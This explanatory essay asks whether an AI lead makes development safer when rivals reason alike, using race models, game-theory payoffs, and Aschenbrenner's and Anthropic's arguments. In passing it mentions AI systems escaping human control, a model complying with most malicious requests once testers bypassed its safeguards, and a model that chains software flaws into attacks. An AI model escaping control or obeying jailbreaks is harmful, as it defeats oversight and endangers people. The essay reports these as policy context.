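# Does a lead in AI make development safer when rivals reason the same way?

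## The claim, and what changes when rivals make it too

A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. The *lead*, or capability gap, is how far the most capable developer is ahead of the next one, usually measured in months. Some of these companies, and some people in government, believe the *safety-through-lead claim*, which is that a larger lead lowers the risk of disaster because the developer can use it to take care. A developer with a rival close behind has to match the rival's speed, but one with a larger lead can hold a system back for testing, move staff and computing power to safety research, or wait. The disasters people have in mind include AI systems that escape human control and new weapons of mass killing.

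Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead makes AI development safer in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and progress to become very fast. During this period, he thinks, the leader may need to stop for six months or devote much of its computing power to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. An alliance of democracies with a two-year lead could use some of it this way, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin and would almost certainly race. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made a similar proposal in a 2025 interview reported in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He suggested using export controls to stay two years ahead of China, then spending some of that time on safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026)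 sets the target at 12 to 24 months. In a close race, the company argues, developers would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate.

### The chain of premises

The argument has five premises: the developer is more careful than its rivals; pulling ahead does not make those rivals speed up; the lead lasts until care matters most; the developer then uses the lead for safety rather than to get further ahead; and the time gained this way lowers the risk.

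A lead gives slack to any developer, careful or not, so the premise about greater care is mainly a reason for one developer to lead rather than another. Anthropic's evidence for that premise compares countries. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. A US government testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These differences are large, but Anthropic has a stake in the answer, and they don't show whether it is more careful than OpenAI or Google.

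A follower's speed in AI depends partly on the leader's, because the follower has more to copy when the leader speeds up and less when it slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work. These developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price.

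Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. If there is no such line, a leader can never use its whole lead for safety, and it is unclear how much it would be willing to use. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead is far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies seemed to imply that more is always better. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, drawing a similar conclusion from an American lead of six to nine months: "every month counts". If a leader always thinks its lead is too short, it will never use that time for safety work.

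*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple calculation to argue that extra time helps safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work.) Suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers then have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives, while laws and treaties hardly speed up at all. A reasonable reply is that alignment research needs the most capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a slow year early on may teach little. Even if that is right, the time a lead provides can still help, but how much it helps depends on when the developer uses it.

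### Three readings

People who disagree about whether a lead makes AI development safer may be assuming different things about what rivals do. In an invented example, a leader is 24 months away from a dangerous capability and a follower is 30 months away. Each can race, developing capability as fast as possible, or pace itself, holding capability back so that safety work can keep up.

If the follower's behaviour doesn't change, the claim is close to arithmetic. Suppose a leader on course to arrive in month 24, six months ahead of the follower, spends heavily and arrives in month 18 instead. Its lead doubles to 12 months, but it has given up six months of calendar time to gain six months of slack. If it then pauses for those six months, it reaches month 24 with its old lead. Its gain is that it waited with a more capable system at hand, which helps only if safety work goes better late than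 early.

The result depends on how the follower responds. If the follower saves three months of its own, the lead grows from six months to nine instead of 12. If the leader's push frightens the follower's government into paying for a much larger effort, the lead may shrink.

Finally, suppose every developer tries to get further ahead for the sake of safety. The follower now saves six months too. The leader arrives in month 18 and the follower in month 24, so the lead is still six months, but the world has lost half a year to prepare. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) states that "advantage is necessarily relative". Two rivals can both be fast or careful, but they cannot both be ahead. The safety-through-lead claim is therefore far harder to defend under reciprocity, the condition that rivals reason the same way and respond to what the developer does.

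A leader can also widen the gap by slowing the follower down, as export controls are meant to do. A six-month delay to the follower makes the dates months 24 and 36 with no calendar time lost, which counts in favour of such measures. But the follower can apply the same rule and narrow the gap by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres.

The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* turns the reading with a fixed rival into a formula. Let f be the developer's chance of deploying first, and s₁ and s₂ the safety levels of the developer and its rival, meaning the chance that each one's AI, if it wins, causes no disaster. The developer values its own safe win at a, the rival's safe win at b, and a disaster at 0. Its expected payoff is

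f·a·s₁ + (1 − f)·b·s₂

and moving a little effort from safety to capability pays only if

(relative fall in s₁) ÷ (relative rise in f) < 1 − (b·s₂)/(a·s₁).

If the developer values the rival's safe win at half of its own and thinks the rival equally careful, the right-hand side is 0.5. The developer should then accept a 1 percent relative loss of safety for any relative gain of more than 2 percent in its chance of winning. If it thinks the rival is only half as careful, the right-hand side rises to 0.75, and a gain of about 1.4 percent is enough. So the less careful it thinks the rival is, the more corners it should cut. If the rival has the same low opinion of the developer, both cut corners because each thinks the other is reckless, and at most one of them can be right.

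How much safety developers give up depends on how the winner is decided. If whoever puts slightly more into capability is certain to win, as in the essay's starting model and roughly in the better-known one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each side always gains by putting in slightly more than the other. The result is a "safety race to the bottom". If the winner is uncertain, a developer has less reason to give up safety, and it has none once its rival is careful enough that b·s₂ is as large as a·s₁.

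### Race if you expect the other to race

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can show where such reasoning leads. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An outcome can be stable in this sense without being good.

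Three small games cover most of what people say about AI races. In each table, the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to depict the view they oppose. Only the order of the numbers matters.

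| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. The rule "race if you expect the other to race" therefore leads both to race, but A would race whatever it expected B to do. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, and reassurance won't change that unless the payoffs change.

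Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Next they cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring the power over everyone else that proponents expect. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back, and still has a higher one if the rival races. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

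Some people who call the situation a prisoner's dilemma may not believe it is one. If a player would rather both sides race than both hold back, the game is a deadlock, and there is no shared loss to avoid. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in each single round, and only the accumulating risk of disaster changes that. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe earn 59 each, while two who never do earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Restraint is therefore in their joint interest only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent.

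In a stag hunt, or assurance game, restraint is each side's best choice if it expects the other to hold back, and racing is best if it does not. Katzke and Futerman, who think that the contest for superintelligence looks like this, supply the payoffs. (Their printed table fits their text only with B's number first; the order here is A's, then B's.)

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
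| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria, both holding back and both racing. Each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the rule "race if you expect the other to race" produces whichever outcome the players already expected. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is better than one in nine. If the 10s were 3s, the order of the outcomes would stay the same, but the chance would have to be better than one in two. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if the preference for joint restraint is mild. Both equilibria do remain in that case, but holding back requires much more trust in the other player.

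Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight for each other. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on strategic scenarios, links it to brinkmanship, while linking capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. These payoffs are only an illustration:

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
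| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Now a player that is certain its rival will race does best to give way, so "race if you expect the other to race" is bad advice, and two players who follow it can both end up racing, which is the worst outcome. In each pure-strategy equilibrium, one side races and the other gives way, so each side has a motive to appear committed to racing. If neither can convince the other and both choose at random, each races with probability one half in equilibrium, and both race a quarter of the time.

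In chicken, unlike the other two games, losing the race is better than both sides racing. The argument "they will race, so we must" therefore fails for anyone who thinks that a disaster would be worse than a rival's victory and that a mutual race makes disaster likely enough. States may not rank the outcomes that way. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers subjection to China as bad as human extinction, it will choose to build.

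All three tables treat the players as equals, but a lead makes them unequal. In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues model two states with a capability gap. They find a range of cases in which the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In these cases a lead does make the leader careful, but the leader's caution also gives the follower its chance to overtake.

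### Companies and states

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with states behind them, and races between states. A lead can make development safer in one of these and not in another. A government can bind two companies in its country to the same rule, but no higher authority can bind the United States and China. A company that loses to a domestic competitor loses customers and perhaps its independence, whereas a state that loses may fear for its survival. The race between the same two developers could therefore be a stag hunt if they are under one government and a prisoner's dilemma if they are not.

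Amodei, in an essay that Qian quotes, writes that the lead of American companies over Chinese ones limits how far democracies can slow down. But American companies hold that lead collectively. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, OpenAI or Google would pass it long before a Chinese company did. Employees of the leading American developers said much the same in a petition that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026. So a country can have a comfortable lead while none of its companies has room to slow down alone, and the companies could use the country's lead to work on safety only if they agreed to slow down together or their government made them.

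## What a lead buys in the simplest model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a few lines of algebra to model a race to build AI, and several later models build on it. It appeared first as a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then in the journal AI and Society in 2016. In the model, a lead makes the leader more careful, by an amount that can be calculated exactly.

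### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the risk.

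A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. A win with no precautions is therefore worth nothing, so teams care about safety even though it slows them down.

The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe win than its own. It runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, which is how the United States sees it in Katzke and Futerman's example. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain the values in between as proportions, so at e = 0.4 a rival's win is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its whole market to a competitor has high enmity even if their employees are friends. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out values above 1, which would describe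 teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

One unit of capability helps a team in the race as much as going from full precautions to none. If full precautions would delay a team by a year, a lead of 0.2 is about ten weeks. The model doesn't include time, so this conversion is rough, but it shows that the size of a lead matters relative to the delay that precautions cause. A six-month lead is large if full precautions take three months and small if they take five years.

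### How the follower limits the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams, each team knows both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower must cut its own safety level to s − Δ to match the leader's score, and slightly below that to win.

Winning this way is worth s − Δ to the follower, because it gets 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does not bother to overtake if

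s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

Taking (1 − e)s from both sides and adding Δ gives e·s ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it goes up to that limit:

leader's safety level = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could catch up by cutting its safety to 0.2, but winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety halves to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the lead is 0.5 or more, the leader takes full precautions.

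Small steps could bring the teams to this point. If both begin with full precautions and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the follower can cut its safety to 0.79 and take first place, which is worth 0.79 to it instead of the 0.5 it would get if the leader won safely. The leader then trims its own safety to 0.98 and is ahead again. The follower goes to 0.77, and the cuts continue until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, where the follower no longer gains from another cut. Both teams end up worse off, because the leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2, when full precautions on both sides would have given them 1 and 0.5.

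The rules also allow equilibria in which the leader is less careful. If the follower chose a safety level of 0.1, the leader could not go above 0.3 without losing. But the follower would then be prepared to win with a system worth 0.1 to it, even though the leader's win would be worth 0.15 to it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. As they reduced the luck toward zero, the leader's safety level approached Δ/e, which is a good reason to treat Δ/e as the answer.

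At e = 1 the formula becomes s = Δ, so the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety, which matches the everyday idea that a lead is spare time. When enmity is lower, the leader can spend more than its lead, because the follower has less to gain from overtaking and would have to run a serious risk of disaster to do it. At e = 0.5, a team that needs a year for full precautions can take them with a six-month lead.

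Lower enmity can therefore raise safety, just as a longer lead can. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and his co-authors suggest sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and his co-authors analyse a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner must give half to causes that all the developers value at 80 percent of what they would value the profits themselves. Losing is then less bad, so effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With the same lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and both teams are better off even after the donation. These gains depend on rivals believing the pledge, and a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to break it.

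### The risk before anyone knows who is ahead

A lead of 0.2 is only one possible draw, so to find how dangerous the race is overall, we have to average over all possible leads. When two teams draw capabilities between 0 and μ, small leads are more common than large ones. The probability density of a lead Δ is 2(μ − Δ)/μ², and the average lead is μ/3.

If μ is at least e, leads above e carry no risk, so the total is the integral of the risk times the density from 0 to e:

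risk = ∫ (1 − Δ/e) · 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

*Racing to the Precipice* gives a longer expression for any number of teams. For two teams it is (μ − e)³/(3eμ²) − μ/(3e) + 1, and multiplying out the cube gives the same result. If μ is less than e, no lead is large enough for full precautions, and the risk is 1 − μ/(3e).

With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the total risk of disaster is about 42 percent. In a quarter of races the lead is at least 0.5 and nothing goes wrong, but in about a fifth the lead is below 0.1 and disaster is more than 80 percent likely. A race with exactly the average lead would have a risk of 33 percent, so reasoning from the average lead understates the total risk. Larger leads can't offset the close races because safety reaches its maximum of 1 at a lead of 0.5, and any lead beyond that doesn't reduce the risk further.

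The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, the teams are practically equal, whoever takes fewer precautions wins, and in equilibrium nobody takes any. Doubling μ to 2 lowers the risk in the example to 23 percent. Halving enmity to 0.25 has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the ratio of e to μ. Developers can't do much about μ, but they may have some choice of technical path, and Armstrong and his co-authors recommend steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions brings little advantage.

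Extra teams make the race more dangerous when everyone knows everyone's capabilities. The leader has to worry only about its gap over the second-place team, but that gap is usually smaller when there are more teams. It averages μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five. With e = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 23 to 45 percent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result with a model in which labs choose how fast to go, and each has more reason to race when there are more of them.

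### When teams know less

The formula Δ/e assumes all teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They defend the last case by pointing out that a developer may know its staff and budget well and still have no idea how hard AI is to build.

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 equally careful rivals. Cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e·s, so the gain is ε·e·s/μ. The loss is ε/n, because the team is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(e·n), and if this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

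A team that knows only its own capability c chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful than weaker ones because they expect to win anyway.

Putting numbers into the three sets of formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | e | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
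| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the race is always safest when the teams know nothing about how close it is. Each team then has to choose one level of precaution for both close and lopsided races, and a small cut in safety changes who wins only if the race is close. Once the teams learn that it is close, they have a strong reason to cut safety.

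The paper's abstract states that the danger grows as teams know more, but the comparison between private and public knowledge is less simple, as the paper explains. With two teams and e = 0.5, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if μ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous above that. When capabilities are private, a bad outcome requires a weak winner, and the winner is weak only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a bad outcome can also occur if two strong teams are close together. As μ grows, it becomes very unlikely that all the teams are weak, while a close race at the top remains fairly likely. Extra teams also make it less likely that all are weak, so they can make the private race safer when μ is high. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk in the private race is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, the ranking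 also depends on how much luck there is.

Of the model's three information conditions, only the one in which capabilities are public directly supports the claim that a lead makes development safer. Take a team with a capability of 1.2 and enmity of 0.5. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 whether its rival's capability is 1.1 or 0.1. If capabilities are public, it chooses 0.2 against the first rival and 1 against the second. A lead therefore makes a team more careful only if the team knows about it, and teams that know the race is close become less careful.

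### Nobody can compete for the lead

With capabilities public, a larger lead always means a safer leader in this model, until the lead is as large as e. This supports the claim that having a lead makes development safer, but it is much weaker support for trying to get one. Capabilities are assigned at random before the race starts, and teams choose only how careful to be. If both teams somehow raised their capability by the same amount, neither the lead nor the risk would change.

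Both teams do better when the lead is larger, because the leader's expected payoff is Δ/e and the follower's is (1 − e)Δ/e. At e = 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's payoff from 0.4 to 0.8 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4. In this model, a follower that cannot get in front should therefore want to fall further behind, so that the leader can take more safety precautions. Few real followers seem to think this way, perhaps because a close second place in AI still brings customers and another chance to win later.

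A follower that could get in front would often want to. Suppose the leader is 0.5 ahead and e = 0.5. The leader takes full precautions, and the follower's payoff is 0.5. If the follower could jump to a lead of 0.3, it would choose a safety level of 0.6 and its payoff would rise to 0.6, while the former leader's would drop from 1 to 0.3. The chance of disaster would rise from zero to 40 percent, and the former leader would have an even stronger reason to jump back than the follower had to jump ahead. The model doesn't include what a team would have to give up to gain capability, so we can't calculate where the jumping would stop.

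### Luck, shared disasters and time

Emery-Xu and his co-authors make the team with the highest score likely, rather than certain, to win. If k is the difference between two teams' scores, the team in front wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·k)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. When m is very large, the team in front almost always wins, as in the original model.

For two evenly matched teams with e = 0.5, the payoffs imply a safety level of 4/m, up to a maximum of 1. If m is 4, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning, and both teams take full precautions. If m is 10, the same advantage gives a 73 percent chance, and both choose a safety level of 0.4, which requires a lead of 0.2 in the original model. Without luck, evenly matched teams take no precautions, so a modest amount of luck can increase safety as a lead does. Emery-Xu and his co-authors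 expect m to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for something that works. By that standard, developers who mainly scale up known methods are probably closer to the original model.

Because the follower might win by luck, its own safety level also matters. In the public case the follower chooses (1 − e)Δ/e, which is half the leader's level at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 1. A low level is harmless if the follower is certain to lose, but a bitter enemy that might win by luck is very dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a moderately adversarial laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, the opposite of the result here.

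A losing team may also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before the race is over. Emery-Xu and his co-authors let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total. With the leader at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, an equal weighting lowers the combined safety level to 0.3 before anyone changes their behaviour. Teams then become less careful too, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If teams don't know their capabilities and e = 0.5, equal weighting cuts the safety they choose by a quarter, unless they were already well within the range where full precautions are worthwhile. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) raises the related possibility that a follower close to the frontier adds almost as much risk as the leader.

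In this model, a disaster that hits everyone leads to less caution than one that hurts only the team responsible, because a careless leader leaves the follower with little to lose by being careless too. Suppose instead that the leader's disaster left the follower with 1 − e, exactly what it gets from the leader's safe win. The follower would then stay back as long as s − Δ ≤ 1 − e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that a catastrophe shared by both sides cancels out of the decision to race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the other case, in which only the developer that ignores precautions suffers the setback. Real developers face both kinds of disaster. Losing control of a powerful AI would presumably hit everyone, while a lawsuit or a ruined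 reputation mostly hits one company.

Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from this sharing. In his model, a catastrophe destroys what every lab hopes to gain, but each lab counts only its own loss when choosing its speed. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and about 4 percent if they all go at the speed that is best for them jointly. He attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest for commercial leadership and the rest to the harm that each lab ignores. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent instead, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. These results describe an assumed scenario, since the 75 percent is an input from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs race at the speed he assumed.

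The score c − s also treats every precaution as a delay. Miles Brundage questions this in comments on Nick Bostrom's version of the model. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reproduces the comments. He argues that customers may prefer safer systems, and that AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, developers would take those precautions even without a lead, and a lead would matter only for precautions that slow development. He thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality and is mainly useful for probing assumptions.

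Any team in this model can choose full safety (s = 1) if it accepts a lower score, so the only obstacle is the risk of losing the race. But if racing cuts short the time for safety research, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a team could have a comfortable lead before anybody knows how to use it to make AI safe.

The teams in the 2013 model also choose their precautions only once, so a team cannot build up a lead first and use it later to slow down, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead lets two firms choose their speed at every date, so each can respond when the other slows down.

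## The case that a lead makes AI safer

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to reach the most dangerous period, when AI systems have taken over AI research, with time to spare, but he does not ask it to be careful throughout. A healthy lead, he writes in *Situational Awareness*, gives the leader "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead" to get safety right.

Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Amodei also expect a lead to let the leader set standards that others follow, strengthen its position in negotiations, and keep the most powerful AI away from a careless or authoritarian rival. A lead gives extra time for safety work only if the leader slows down at some point, but these other benefits could come even if it never does.

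### Time at the dangerous moment

The six-month delay Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. If the lead were two months, the same delay would put the rival four months ahead, and he thinks that by then a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

A developer can also lose its lead to theft. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal their key algorithms, or even the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. A thief who took fewer precautions could then get through the dangerous period before the original developer. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the companies secured before anything else. Better security protects a lead without speeding up anyone's development, and it does no harm if every rival improves its security too.

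In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he wants to slow down now when he saw little point in it three years earlier. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, whereas current ones are well worth studying. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Democracies acting alone can take only as much of that time as their lead over China allows because, Amodei argues, falling behind China would bring its own dangers (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He wants them to keep that lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

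The United States does not have a lead of a year or two. If its lead is six or seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, a one-year delay would put American companies about five months behind unless China slowed down too. To delay that long without falling behind, the United States would need either a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown, which is why Amodei's plan ends with an attempt at global coordination.

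Slowing down may shrink the lead less than this subtraction implies, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk points out that if American companies kept developing at full speed but tested each model for six more months before release, Chinese companies would wait six more months for new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. But this is not the slowdown Amodei wants, because capabilities inside the American companies would keep growing at the same rate. Limiting the computing power used for development would be closer. ChinaTalk expects that the US would then lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

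Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead should be measured in computing power rather than months, and estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more chips can make faster progress by running more AI researchers and experiments at once. A leader that slowed down would still own its chips and could pull away again later. The US would therefore seem able to slow down without permanently losing its lead, but only while it keeps its advantage in computing power, and Parrack lists the failure of export controls among the objections to his argument.

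### Setting the standards

Anthropic's *2028* describes two futures. In the good one, the American government has cut off China's access to advanced chips and American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further ahead. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. According to Anthropic, this lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. It also attracts allies and customers, who give those rules more weight and extend the lead.

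In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. They are cheap and good enough, and they run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres across much of the world, so authoritarian governments have a lot of influence over how people use AI.

In the good future, nobody slows down and American companies are still releasing models with large jumps in capability, but development is safer because democracies write rules while they are ahead. A large lead would take away one excuse governments have for not regulating, the fear of falling behind, but it would not make them regulate.

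In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes how a group of democracies could spread its rules. The members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to everyone else. They would coordinate their testing requirements and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards, and Amodei hopes they all eventually would.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as his precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they promised not to build bombs, and it backed the arrangement with military power. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, after the two rivals had negotiated its terms. The treaty restrained countries that had no bomb, so it is weaker evidence that a leader can impose rules on its main competitor.

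In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls his version of standard-setting among companies a "race to the top". He means that Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can afford it, and uses the market to make others follow. He says the phrase does not mean a careful company hurrying to build safe AI before a careless one builds unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

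Rivals who reason the same way strengthen the case for a lead, because Amodei wants them to imitate the leader. But they can imitate its speed as well as its caution. Amodei accepts this, writing that a leading company can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example gives others a reason to join both the race to superintelligence and the race to set an example.

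Amodei also says that a company can lead by example from second place, though less effectively. The case for being first therefore depends on how much influence the top position adds, and his recruitment stories don't show that. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei cited as an example a four-month delay to Mythos, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks.

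### A stronger position in negotiations

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between evenly matched rivals would collapse. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, they still had thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would not have changed the balance. But if a lead of a few months in superintelligence can be decisive, a small secret violation could be enough to win, and each side would fear that the other was planning one.

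He would rather the United States wait to negotiate until it is clear that it will win. The United States would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

The offer would reach China when it had most to fear. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives to attack a rival's data centres before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead, and he proposes the deal partly to avoid such an attack. China would also have to believe the promise of non-interference, and the larger the American lead, the less China could do if the United States broke it.

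Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts now, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes, proposes that a democratic coalition achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of powerful AI with countries that support its strategy.

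Some reactions to the September essay suggest that openly seeking an advantage can make talks harder. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the plan an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance". In a reader's letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and he would start from what both sides stand to lose.

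Yet China Daily also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone. Amodei, in a footnote to his November essay, welcomed American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a modest achievement, but the two governments made that progress with a gap of six or seven months, shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends.

### Keeping AI from a worse actor

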